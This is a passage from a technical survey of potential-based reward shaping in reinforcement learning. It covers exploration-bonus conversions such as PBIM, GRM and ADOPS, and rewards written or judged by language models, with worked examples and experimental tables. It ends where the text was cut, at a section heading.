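The agent learned much faster with the step penalty, alone or combined with the goal reward, than with the goal reward alone, as Koenig and Simmons's theory predicts. The three rewards differ only by a constant potential and a change of scale, so the wider gaps are a poor explanation for the faster learning.

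Adding a potential of 1 in every state, including the goal, and 0 after the episode ends changes the goal reward to 0.95 × 1 − 1 = −0.05 in an ordinary state and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 at the goal. Multiplying by 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 then gives the step penalty, with values of −1 and 0. The potential leaves the gap at 0.0024, and the multiplication raises it to 0.0485. The third reward is 21 times the goal reward, plus a constant potential of 20, so its gap is 21 times as wide as the goal reward's.

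The subjective discounts also depend on the scale of the reward here, because Sowerby and colleagues required a gap of at least 0.01. With the step penalty, the gap at the left end is γ̃⁵⁹, which falls to 0.01 at γ̃ = 0.9249. A penalty of 10 per step would lower the subjective discount to about 0.89 without making the task easier. The goal reward has no subjective discount only because its gap is already below 0.01 at the task's own discount factor.

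Scaling the rewards doesn't change the behavior of a greedy or ε-greedy Q-learner whose table starts at zero. If every reward is 20 times larger, so is every entry, and the same action has the highest value. The learner's speed therefore comes from the constant potential, which by Wiewiora's theorem is equivalent to starting every entry at 1 and using only the goal reward. This comparison provides no evidence for using rewards that aren't potential-based.

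Other learners do respond to the reward's scale. A softmax policy with a temperature of 0.01 picks the better of two actions 56% of the time if their values differ by 0.0024 and 99% of the time if they differ by 0.0485, though dividing the temperature by 20 has the same effect. If the table starts at values other than zero, scaling the reward changes how optimistic or pessimistic those initial values are. For neural networks, a larger reward can be worse, as in Wong and Campajola's market.

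### Subgoals on the chain

The chain experiments with subgoals used rewards that were not potential-based. Sowerby and colleagues placed 19 subgoals, one at every third state. In one version, each subgoal had a reward of −0.7, the goal had 1, and all other states had −1. In the other, they used the linear program to set a separate reward for each subgoal, and subgoals closer to the goal got higher rewards.

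These rewards depend only on the state the agent is in, so both moves from a state earn the same reward. A potential-based reward could match this only if the states to the left and right had equal potentials.

Learning was significantly faster with the rising rewards than with the constant ones, with a subjective discount of 0.8232 instead of 0.9510. Learning with constant subgoal rewards was even slower than with a goal reward and a step penalty but no subgoals. The program also produced a reward with a separate value for every state, which lowered the subjective discount to 0.2128. This reward did much better than another dense reward whose gap was close to zero.

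Sowerby and colleagues didn't test V* as a potential. With that potential and a table that starts at zero, a greedy agent would waste at most 117 steps over all its training, so a better reward could save little.

### Invariance as a constraint

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) compares shaping that uses V* as the potential with rewards that preserve optimality but aren't potential-based. ExpRD, the method for designing these rewards, first appeared in a 2021 paper by Devidze, Radanovic, Kamalaruban and Singla. It assumes a teacher who knows the optimal policy and wants a reward that agents can learn from quickly and people can read easily. ExpRD can limit rewards to a few states, while a V* potential gives almost every state a reward.

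ExpRD makes policy invariance a constraint in an optimization problem. Under the new reward, the target action in each state must beat every wrong action by at least the state's gap under the original reward. Any policy that is optimal under the new reward is then optimal for the task, but the reverse need not hold. If two routes are equally good, the new reward may favor one of them, which a potential can't do.

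Within these constraints, ExpRD maximizes a measure of informativeness. The measure compares actions by the rewards the agent would collect over h steps if it took the action and then followed the target policy, for several values of h from 1 to 32. The score drops wherever the target action beats a wrong action by less than the original gap. Devidze proves that using V* as the potential produces the full original gap at every horizon, including in the immediate reward, so it always gets the highest possible score.

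The first test used a seven-by-seven grid divided into four rooms. The only task reward was 10 at the goal, and 10% of moves went in a random direction. The agent used Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5 and explored 10% of the time. The table shows how many episodes the agent needed, averaged over 40 runs, to earn 75% or 95% of the best possible return.

| Reward | States with a reward | Episodes to 75% | Episodes to 95% |
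|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1 | 6,752 | 20,570 |
| V* potential | 49 | 5 | 15 |
| ExpRD, all states allowed | 49 | 48 | 90 |
| ExpRD, five states chosen by the algorithm | 6 | 280 | 822 |
| ExpRD, five states chosen by hand | 6 | 773 | 14,252 |
| Hand-designed reward in the same five states | 6 | Never | Never |
| Potential computed from the hand-designed reward | 49 | 79 | 146 |

The V* potential was by far the fastest, which fits the thesis's description of a "dramatic speed-up". ExpRD with all states allowed took six times as many episodes to reach 95% of the best return, although its informativeness score was equally high and its smallest action gap was much larger (1.51, compared with 0.0009 for the potential). With a gap of 0.0009, choosing the second-best action once in that state barely lowers the return, so widening the gap does little to help the agent reach 95%.

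The choice of U probably explains much of the difference. With V* as the potential and a table that starts at zero, the entries for optimal actions are correct from the start. ExpRD's measure ignores starting values, so the agent may have to learn large values even for optimal actions.

The hand-designed reward gave 1 for the optimal action in each of five chosen states and −1 for the others. It led the agent to a bad policy. Using the optimal values under that reward as a potential prevented this, and the agent then learned faster than with ExpRD's five-state rewards. A potential derived from a faulty reward can therefore be useful, though it gives up the sparseness that ExpRD was designed to provide.

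One detail makes the V* result less clear as evidence about potentials. Devidze averaged the bonus over all the places a move might lead:

F(s, a) = γE[V*(s')] − V*(s).

Ordinary shaping uses the state the agent actually reaches. Near the goal, a correct move that slipped backwards would be penalized by about 1, which would noticeably lower the entry for that move at a learning rate of 0.5. The averaged bonus removes this randomness and gives every optimal action exactly zero. It produces the same optimal values as ordinary shaping, but calculating it requires the transition probabilities. The averaged bonus preserves the optimal policy without being strictly potential-based, so an ordinary V* potential might need more than 15 episodes.

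### Learners that don't use a table of values

In the second task, the agent had to pick up a key near one end of a line and carry it to the other end. Devidze computed the rewards from a coarse version of the line with 40 states. Q-learners that divided the line more finely learned quickly with a V* potential or with either of two ExpRD rewards, but failed with the task reward alone.

A REINFORCE agent with a neural network gave a similar result over 20 runs. The potential's success here is surprising because a potential shouldn't change REINFORCE's average update. The 150-step limit on episodes is a likely reason. If the final state kept its potential when time ran out, the last 20 or so actions would get credit for ending in a promising state.

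A later chapter, based on a 2024 paper with Kamalaruban and Singla, describes a teacher that adapts the reward to the learner's current policy. The teacher raises the reward of actions that are better than the learner's average choice, especially those the learner already takes often. A wrong action's disadvantage must stay at least as large as it was originally.

Devidze tested this in the room grid with a REINFORCE agent that stored its policy in a table. To keep the reward readable, Devidze required it to be constant within each of ten regions. Over 40 runs, the agent learned significantly faster with the adaptive reward than with the task reward or a fixed ExpRD reward. The advantage was greater for a group of learners that started with different bad habits at the doorways. Devidze did not test a potential in this experiment, but the result shows that rewards with a guarantee can speed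 up a kind of learner whose average update a potential barely affects.

### What the designer has to know

These methods require a lot of knowledge. Sowerby and colleagues' linear program takes the target policy and the transition probabilities as inputs, and ExpRD also uses the optimal value of every action. Devidze notes that estimates can replace the exact values, but how well the constraints then preserve the policy depends on the accuracy of the estimates. A designer with all this information could compute V* and use it as a potential, or give the agent the policy directly.

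Some safe bonuses require less knowledge. A penalty for bumping into a wall requires knowing only that standing still never helps. In the five-by-five grid, once the agent had learned to avoid the walls, the penalty would reduce an average random trip to the far corner from about 107 moves to 85. A constant potential requires even less knowledge and makes the agent search systematically, so the penalty adds little to it.

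A bonus of any form also keeps the optimal policy if it is small enough, and the designer needs only a lower bound on the gap to choose its size. The smallest gap in that grid is about 0.048. A bonus of 0.004 for each step towards the goal can add up to at most 0.004/(1 − 0.9) = 0.04, which is less than the gap, so it can't change the optimal policy.

This bonus can still slow learning. Moving back and forth earns a discounted total of about 0.02, while untried moves have a value of zero if the value table starts at zero. A greedy agent can therefore keep repeating this loop until a random move takes it out, even though the loop is far from optimal.

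For tabular Q-learning, there is little evidence that dropping the potential-based form while keeping the optimal policy speeds up learning. In tasks without random effects, using V* as the potential leaves little room for improvement, and in the room grid the averaged V* bonus beat every ExpRD reward. Non-potential rewards are most likely to help with a policy-gradient learner, or in a task so random that single outcomes are misleading. Even in those cases, the designer usually has to know most of the solution before the agent starts learning.

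## Exploration bonuses rewritten in potential form

The restriction to potentials should slow learning most when the bonus rewards novelty, because novelty bonuses depend on what the agent has already done. A count-based bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to a state. A curiosity bonus rewards steps whose outcome a neural network predicted badly, and it shrinks as the network improves. Random network distillation (RND) trains one network to imitate another with fixed random weights and uses the error, which is large in unfamiliar states, as the bonus. With any of these, the first step into a state may get a bonus of 1 and the same step later only 0.1, whereas a fixed potential over states gives the same bonus both times.

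Novelty bonuses can also change the optimal policy. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes an agent in a maze that kept watching a screen of random images because it could never learn to predict them. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two newer bonuses, E3B and NovelD, are not potential-based and may alter the optimal policy. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to convert such bonuses into a form that preserves the optimal policy without losing the learning speed they provide.

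### Learning a potential from the bonus

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) proposed the first general conversion, DPBA, which is the baseline in the BiPaRS tests. In DPBA, the agent learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), and uses them as potentials that come to reproduce the bonus.

DPBA was tested on a cart-pole task with episodes of up to 10,000 steps and a bonus for pushing in the direction the pole was leaning. When each method used its own best discount factor, agents balanced the pole over the last ten of 100 episodes for an average of 9,982 steps with DPBA, 9,511 with the raw bonus and 5,115 with no bonus. When all three used a discount factor of 0.8, the averages were 8,662, 6,357 and 5,115.

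However, *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* showed that Harutyunyan and colleagues' proof of policy invariance was wrong. They summed the shaping rewards from the first step of learning, which leaves −Φ₀(s, a), and concluded that starting Φ at zero guarantees policy invariance. But the agent also chooses actions at later steps, and the sum from step t leaves −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at that step. Because Φ is trained on the negated bonus, −Φₜ(s, a) approaches the discounted sum of all bonuses after that action. The agent's Q-values therefore end up including the raw bonus in full.

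The paper showed this in a two-by-two grid with γ = 0.3, a reward of 1 at the goal and a bonus of 1 for each step away from it. From a cell beside the goal, stepping away and back forever earns 1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + …, or about 1.1, while entering the goal earns 1. The DPBA agent never settled on the shortest route, even with more random exploration. The original experiments used only good advice, so the problem could not appear in them.

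Adding Φₜ(s, a) back when the agent chooses an action restores the optimal policy but removes the speedup. In the same small grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than with none. A positive bonus makes Φ fall over time, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards. This discourages the recommended actions. The paper's solution was to fade the advice out during training.

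### Repaying the bonus before the episode ends

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, found a conversion that needs no second set of values. Let Fₜ be the bonus at step t, and Uₜ the discounted total of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then

Fₜ = Uₜ − γUₜ₊₁,

which is potential-based shaping with −Uₜ as the potential. Nobody needs to know Uₜ in advance, because the agent only receives Fₜ. The bonus changes the optimal policy only because its total over the episode depends on what the agent does.

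Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), cancels this total. It leaves every bonus unchanged until the last step of an episode of N steps, and replaces the last one with

−(F₀/γᴺ⁻¹ + F₁/γᴺ⁻² + … + F_{N−2}/γ).

From any step onwards, the converted bonuses add up to the negative of the bonuses the agent has already received, adjusted for discounting. The current action can't change that sum, so the converted bonuses don't change which action is best. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. This excludes empowerment, a bonus for states where the agent's later actions have a lot of influence, but allows RND and most other novelty bonuses.

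*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends the idea to generalized reward matching (GRM), which can subtract each bonus earlier. The simplest version subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. The paper proves that GRM can express every potential-based bonus that meets its condition for policy invariance.

Suppose an agent enters two new cells in turn, goes back to the first, and then enters the goal. Its bonus for entering a cell is 1 divided by the number of visits to that cell, and γ = 0.9.

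| Step | Raw bonus | PBIM | GRM, delay of 2 | GRM, delay of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into a new cell | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Into another new cell | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.11 |
| Back to the first cell | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.73 | −0.61 |
| Into the goal | 1 | −3.16 | −1.79 | −0.56 |
| Discounted total | 3.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent had gone straight from the first cell to the goal, the raw bonuses would have totaled only 1.9. With a task reward of 1 at the goal, the raw bonuses make the detour worth 3.76 and the direct route 2.8. After any of the three conversions, the detour is worth 0.73 and the direct route 0.9, as in the original task.

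With a delay of 1, GRM is a case of Devlin and Kudenko's changing potentials. The potential of a state is the bonus the agent received on arriving there, divided by γ, and GRM subtracts this amount from the reward when the agent leaves. PBIM subtracts the bonus later, so the agent can follow it for many episodes before learning that it cancels out.

But PBIM also imposes a large penalty on the last step. Here the agent receives 1 − 3.16 = −2.16 for entering the goal, so it may at first learn to avoid the goal. Forbes and colleagues reduce this problem by subtracting the running average of past bonuses from each new one. If that average is 0.8, the first three bonuses become 0.2, 0.2 and −0.3, and the repayment shrinks to 0.19.

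### DoorKey: faster learning after conversion

The DoorKey test of PBIM used an eight-by-eight grid where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The agent was a PPO learner with a memory, and it saw at most a seven-by-seven patch of the grid. Its bonus was α/n, where n is the number of visits to the current cell in that episode, counted separately with and without the key. Episodes lasted up to 640 steps, and training lasted 10 million steps.

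The strength of the bonus determines whether an agent gains by delaying. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, an agent about to enter the goal loses 0.005 by waiting a step, but on its first visit to the cell it gains 0.0125. Waiting is worthwhile three times before the bonus becomes too small. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the agent loses 0.01 by waiting a step and gains at most 0.0025.

The table shows the training steps until convergence and the average episode length afterwards. The GRM results come from *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*. "Centered" methods subtract the average bonus.

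| Added reward | Weak bonus: steps | Weak bonus: episode length | Strong bonus: steps | Strong bonus: episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never | 634.8 |
| Raw bonus | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never | 634.7 |
| PBIM, centered | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.01 million | 37.4 | 1.18 million | 37.6 |
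| GRM, delay of 10, centered | 1.85 million | 36.8 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

With the strong bonus, the best potential-based versions converged about five times as fast as the raw bonus and led to much shorter episodes. With the weak bonus, centered PBIM appears slightly slower than the raw bonus, but the comparison is not quite fair. Each method counted as converged when its average episode length first fell below its own final average, so a method with a better final policy had to meet a stricter standard.

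The conversion therefore slowed learning little or not at all here, and it sped learning up where the raw bonus encouraged the agent to dawdle. But each entry seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so smaller differences could be due to chance. The designer also has to choose the delay. With a delay of 1 and no centering, GRM needed 5.39 million steps with the weak bonus and never converged at an intermediate setting.

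### Cliff Walking: a bonus that only distracts

In Cliff Walking, the agent must walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal. The reward is -1 for each step, -100 for falling and +100 for reaching the goal. A tabular Q-learner solves this easily, so the RND bonus, which the researchers scaled up by a factor of 1,000, could only hinder learning. Both papers include this test, with ten runs per method.

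| Added reward | First paper, 4,000 episodes | Second paper, 5,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Learned to reach the goal | Optimal route after about 500 episodes |
| Raw RND | Never reached the goal | Similar returns only after about 4,000 episodes |
| PBIM | Never reached the goal | Slower than no bonus, much faster than raw RND |
| PBIM, centered | Same return as no bonus | About as fast as no bonus |

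The agents in the second paper reduced their random exploration about 12 times as fast, which may explain why more of them succeeded. In both tests, centered PBIM removed nearly all the harm from the bonus, but agents learned no faster than with the task reward alone.

A test with a longer cliff, in a grid 50 cells wide, was meant to show such a speedup. In the first paper, agents with centered PBIM earned significantly more than agents without a bonus, although none of them learned a stable route. In the second paper, agents without a bonus were among the best, with a return of about 48 out of a possible 49. The two papers describe nearly identical settings, so the advantage in the first paper is weak evidence that PBIM speeds up learning on this task.

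### Montezuma's Revenge: when the repayment explodes

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which an agent must explore at length before it scores any points. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the game to compare several conversions of RND, with PPO as the learner. The paper also introduced ADOPS, a conversion that is not potential-based.

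| Bonus | Runs | Final score compared with raw RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, with or without centering | 1 each | Never scored |
| GRM, delay of 1, centered | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher on average |
| ADOPS, phased in | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |

PBIM failed because the episodes were too long. A repayment k steps after a bonus must be 1/γᵏ times as large to cancel it. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 2.7 after 100 steps, about 23,000 after 1,000 and more than 10¹⁹ after 4,500, the longest episode allowed. Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of this size, and the agents almost immediately settled on standing still. In DoorKey, the factor could not exceed about 620.

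Shorter delays avoid the explosion but remove most of the guidance. If an agent crosses equally unfamiliar rooms and earns a raw bonus of 1 on every step, a delay of 1 turns each bonus after the first into 1 − 1/0.99, or about −0.01. The agent is then rewarded only when novelty increases. Shorter delays consistently did better in trial runs, but GRM still did worse than raw RND even with a delay of 1.

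This loss does come from making the bonus potential-based, at least with these two conversions. The experiment does not show that every potential would have failed, since all those Forbes and colleagues tested subtract the whole bonus again before the episode ends.

### Bonuses that depend on the action

ADOPS does not subtract earlier bonuses from later rewards. It lets the total bonus depend on the agent's actions, as long as the bonus does not make a worse action look as good as the best one. A bonus equal to the task reward meets this condition because it doubles every return. Forbes and colleagues use this example to prove that GRM cannot express every safe bonus.

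ADOPS uses two critics, one for the task reward and one for the bonus, and compares each action with the current policy:

- If the action is worse for the task, ADOPS lowers its bonus just enough to keep its combined value below the policy's.
- If the action is at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises its bonus just enough to keep its combined value from falling below the policy's.

A bonus that already satisfies these conditions stays unchanged. Suppose the current policy has a task value of 1 and an expected total bonus of 0.5, for a combined value of 1.5.

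| Action | Task value | Total bonus before | Combined value before | Total bonus after | Combined value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | Just under 0.7 | Just under 1.5 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

Action C keeps twice the bonus of action B, yet B now has the highest combined value. A potential could not produce this difference between the bonuses. Early in training, if the task critic has received no reward and assigns every action the same value, ADOPS never lowers a bonus, so the most novel action keeps its full advantage.

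However, the guarantee is weaker than a potential's. It holds for the policy the agent converges to, if the critics' estimates are accurate and the learner doesn't settle on a policy that a small change would improve. ExpRD needed the correct values of all actions in advance to write a safe reward, whereas ADOPS estimates them during training and can be wrong until the estimates converge.

Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that starts with raw RND and phases in the correction during training. Only this version beat raw RND significantly, and part of its speed came from the early period, when the bonus was effectively unrestricted. Because they compared three versions of ADOPS with raw RND, the p-value of 0.038 is only moderate evidence of an improvement. The evidence that ADOPS beats PBIM and GRM in this game is much stronger.

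### Potentials over everything the agent has learned

*BAMDP Shaping* objects to canceling bonuses at the end of each episode for another reason. What an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next, so a potential that measures knowledge should not drop to zero when the episode ends. The paper makes the potential a function of the learner's entire history h, which contains every state, action and task reward so far:

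F = γΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁).

It treats a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a policy over histories, because the algorithm chooses each action based on all its past experience. The best algorithm earns the most task reward over its lifetime, averaged over the tasks it may face. To do this, it must balance exploring a task against exploiting what it has learned.

Over an unlimited lifetime with a bounded potential, the bonuses telescope to −Φ(h₀), which is the same for every algorithm. The potential therefore preserves the optimal learning algorithm, including how it explores. This is stronger than preserving the optimal final policy, since an agent could waste a million steps on pointless exploration and still learn that policy. The paper also extends the converse of the 1999 result, showing that for any bonus that is not a potential over histories, there is some set of tasks in which the bonus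 makes a suboptimal algorithm score highest.

The paper tested this with a choice between two slot machines, one paying out with probability 0.1 and the other with 0.9. An agent had ten pulls to find and use the better machine, and an outer loop trained it over many such problems. Only the outer loop received the extra reward. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled the first machine that paid out. With the reward derived from this potential, the outer loop found good strategies sooner and still converged to the optimal one. When it received the count itself as a bonus, it produced agents that stuck with the first machine that paid out, even when that was the worse one.

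Most agents learn a policy for one task instead of choosing between learning algorithms. For these agents, the paper proves the weaker result that if the potential is bounded and never falls, any policy that is optimal with the bonus eventually becomes nearly optimal for the task. The agent's choices can still affect the potential at the end of an episode, but a bounded potential that never falls can eventually rise only by negligible amounts.

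One test had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10, and used γ = 0.9. The potential was the number of different levers the agent had tried. After 50 levers, pulling a new one earns a bonus of 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1, and pulling an old one earns −5, so the agent has a reason to try new levers. Once it has tried all of them, every pull earns −10, so the bonus no longer favors any lever. DQN agents tried more levers with this potential than without it, and still learned to pull the rewarding lever every time. By contrast, a bonus for varied behavior kept agents switching between that lever and others.

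MountainCar provides a direct comparison between a state potential and one with memory. A PPO agent that received its displacement from the bottom of the valley as a raw bonus learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would end the bonuses. Using the current displacement as a potential prevented this but didn't speed up learning, because the potential had no memory. When the potential was a smoothed record of the largest displacement so far, the car lost nothing by rolling back, and agents reached the goal sooner than without a bonus.

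The same approach could make curiosity safe. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests splitting the curiosity bonus into a state potential, based on the errors of a frozen prediction model, and a history potential, equal to the best accuracy a learning model has reached on a fixed set of steps, which random images could not raise forever. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) builds its novelty bonus as a difference of potentials from the start, using a learned distance between states that reflects how much they differ for the task.

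### What a learned reward can still do

With memory, a learned reward in potential-based form is still very flexible. Under PBIM, it can take any value on every step except the last, as long as it doesn't depend on future actions. An outer loop could tune such a reward for fast learning, and the conversion would offset the accumulated reward on the last step. The reward could encourage an agent to explore new rooms until it finds the goal and then to return there, as the lifetime rewards of Zheng and colleagues did.

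A potential that carries over between episodes can also reward an agent for gathering information. In the Random ABC task, an agent that looks only one episode ahead never tries A. Suppose the potential rises by 0.5 when the agent first tries A, then stays at that level. Ignoring discounting, that first visit is worth 0.5 on average, compared with 0.25 for C, so the agent tries it. Later visits bring no bonus, so the agent can settle on whichever object is better.

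A reward in potential form cannot keep adding bonuses for a behavior indefinitely without deducting them later. This limit matters most for agents that need continuing bonuses through very long episodes, as in Montezuma's Revenge, where *BAMDP Shaping* did not test its potentials. The bonuses in all these experiments came from visit counts, prediction errors or a designer's idea of progress. An outer loop that tuned a history-based potential for learning speed might find much better ones, but it would have to search over functions of everything the agent has experienced, a far larger space than functions of the current state alone.

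## Whether designers accept the constraint when language models write or receive the rewards

Designers now often have a language model produce the reward, either by writing it as code or by judging how close an agent is to its goal. They also use reinforcement learning to train language models, for example to browse the web or prove theorems. Of six such systems published in 2026, two keep the potential-based form, and the other four drop it, relax it or use only part of it.

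### Rewards written as code

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions in Python from a description of each task. The code could use the agent's position, what it was carrying, and information stored from earlier steps of the episode. PPO agents then trained on this reward for 3,000 episodes. In a second version, the language model could first revise its code up to three times. Before each revision, an agent trained for 500 episodes, and the language model received the results and a list of common mistakes.

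The table shows the success rate over the last 100 episodes in four MiniGrid tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No added reward | First attempt | After revision | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, eight by eight | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

In DoorKey, agents reached 80% success sooner with the revised rewards than with the handwritten one, not counting the trial episodes. Extra training can't explain the gain over agents with no added reward, because those agents still succeeded only 5% of the time after 4,500 episodes.

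Wang, Tang and colleagues state that their rewards do not guarantee policy invariance. They mention potential-based shaping only as a theoretical contrast, give no reason for rejecting it, and don't include it in their main comparison.

A potential-based form would have prevented one of the failures they found. A reward for DoorKey gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal only about 5% of the time. With γ = 0.99, an agent that walks forward on nearly every step collects a discounted total of almost 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1. The approach bonus that failed in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids had the same fault. The potential-based form doesn't help with the other failures, which were code based on a misreading of the task's interface and, more rarely, bonuses too small to matter. A fuller description of the interface eliminated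 the misreadings.

Wang, Tang and colleagues used a warning instead of a guarantee. If a trial agent had a high average reward but succeeded less than 20% of the time, their system told the language model that the agent might be exploiting the reward. The trials added up to 1,500 episodes. Some warnings were false. In two simulated running tasks with no definition of success, the warning appeared every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. In KeyCorridor, switching the warning off raised success from 71% to 100%, though each setting had only three runs.

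Many of the generated rewards gave a single bonus for a milestone, such as picking up the key. A designer could turn such a bonus into a potential that rises by 0.2 when the agent gets the key and returns to zero when the episode ends. In DoorKey that would change little, because every successful episode includes picking up the key. The potential-based form would therefore have kept most of the benefit of the good rewards while ruling out the worst one.

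### The same labels as a reward and as a potential

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko tested one generated signal in both forms. They gave a vision-language model two pictures of a simulated robot arm and a goal such as "Open the microwave door," and the model chose the picture closer to the goal. A smaller network then learned from these choices to score individual pictures, so that the preferred picture in a pair tended to score higher.

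One group of agents received the score as an extra reward on every step. The other group received a potential-based reward, with the score mapped to the range from 0 to 0.9 as the potential. Both groups learned with soft actor-critic (SAC) and received the task reward, which was 1 for every step with the object in its goal position. The vision-language model supplied 20 labels every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 in a full run of a million steps.

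The table compares each form with the task reward alone, over five runs. Always choosing the same picture would give 49.5% correct labels.

| Task | Correct labels | Score as a direct reward | Score as a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a window | 55% | Faster | Faster |
| Open a microwave | 75% | Faster | Faster |
| Press a button | 59% | Interfered with learning | Faster |
| Turn on a burner | 70% | Interfered with learning | Faster |
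| Flip a light switch | 60% | Interfered with learning | Faster |

In the button task, agents learned faster with the potential than with a detailed human-designed reward, even though that reward used information the agents didn't have. In two other tasks, where the labels were no better than chance, the potential still helped slightly, but agents learned more slowly than with the human-designed reward.

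The size of the direct reward may have mattered more than the wrong labels that Müller and Kudenko blame for its failures. The direct reward helped in the window task, where only 55% of labels were correct, and failed in the burner task, where 70% were. They list the same squeezing function for both methods, so the direct reward could reach 1 on every step, for a discounted total of almost 100. Holding the object at the goal still gave at least as much reward per step as anything else. But the agents may have settled for an easy reward before they found the goal, even where the best behavior had hardly changed. A smaller weight on the direct reward might have narrowed the gap, but Müller and Kudenko report no search for one.

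Müller and Kudenko also replaced the vision-language model with a simulated judge of fixed accuracy and did 20 runs at each accuracy level in a door-opening task. Learning became faster as accuracy rose above 60%. When every label was wrong, agents started out worse than unshaped agents but later overtook them. They suggest that even a misleading potential can make exploration more efficient. One possible reason is that a positive potential penalizes standing still, so it works much like optimistic starting values.

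Their main argument for the potential-based form is that it tolerates errors. This let them use small vision-language models that run on a single graphics processor, even though the models' labels might be too inaccurate for a direct reward.

### A language model's progress score

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) make the same argument in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* for language models that read a text description of the state. They use one prompt to have the language model split the task into subgoals and another to have it score progress on the current subgoal from 0 to 1. The score serves as the potential. They argue that wrong scores can then slow learning but can't change the optimal policy, and they recommend that designers either use this form or explain why they need a more general reward.

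Their formula doesn't quite achieve this. For a step from s to s' with the current subgoal g, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g).

Suppose the agent picks up the key, which raises the score for "get the key" to 1. With γ = 0.99, the agent is credited with 0.99 on arrival. The subgoal then changes to "open the door," for which the same state scores only 0.1, so the next step subtracts 0.1 instead of 1. The agent keeps about 0.89, and it could collect a similar amount again if the language model later replaced the plan and returned to an earlier subgoal. Using the new subgoal in the first term would fix this, in line with Devlin and Kudenko's rule for changing potentials. Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result numerically, but only on a three-state task in which the subgoal did not change.

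Their pilot experiment doesn't show whether the potential speeds up learning, because they switched it off. Scoring would have required about two language model calls per step, which would have meant weeks of computing on their hardware. With subgoals but no shaping, agents succeeded in 9.3% of episodes in a small DoorKey grid, compared with 28.1% for ordinary PPO, over three runs of 30,000 steps. No agent got past its first subgoal. The language model wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again," which the completion checker didn't recognize.

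The heavy computation came from querying a large model at every step, which a direct reward from the same model would also require. Müller and Kudenko avoided querying it at every step by training a small network on a few thousand labels.

### Progress rewards for web agents

Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, trained a language model to carry out tasks on websites, with a task reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In their method, MiRA, a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits each task into subgoals and checks which ones the agent has completed. A separate network learns from successful attempts to predict progress, P, as a number from 0 to 1. The added reward for each step is

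α[P(s') − P(s)],

where α sets its strength.

The MiRA paper explains that exact potential-based shaping is rarely tractable when the true potentials are unknown, so practical methods relax the guarantee to make learning easier. This is a weak reason, because the guarantee holds for any potential, however inaccurate. MiRA's reward differs from the exact form only because it omits the discount factor γ and does not return the potential P to zero at the end of an attempt.

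The missing reset can change which policy is best. Without discounting, the added rewards total α times the progress made, so a failed attempt is still rewarded for partial progress. Suppose one policy completes a task 40% of the time and otherwise makes no progress, while another completes it 30% of the time and otherwise reaches P = 0.8. The second policy earns more total reward when α is above 0.22. Wang, Gooding and colleagues say that their shaping doesn't bias the optimal policy, because the critic that predicts success learns only from final outcomes. But the policy learns from the shaped rewards.

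The same credit probably helps the agent learn. MiRA evaluates an action partly by the next step and partly by the attempt's complete return. If P fell to zero at the end, the complete return would carry no information about which action made progress, as with REINFORCE, and the shaping could help only through the one-step part. Because failed attempts keep their credit, the agent can learn from how far they got.

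On 165 web tasks, MiRA raised the success rate of Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, from about 31% to 43% over six rounds of training. An earlier method, WebRL, reached 35%, as did MiRA without the progress reward. In the second round, MiRA was already 7.9 percentage points ahead of the version without subgoals when each agent had two tries per task. The gain shows that Gemini's knowledge of subgoals was useful, but the ablation didn't test whether relaxing the potential-based form helped, because none of its versions used the exact form.

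### When the learner compares whole attempts

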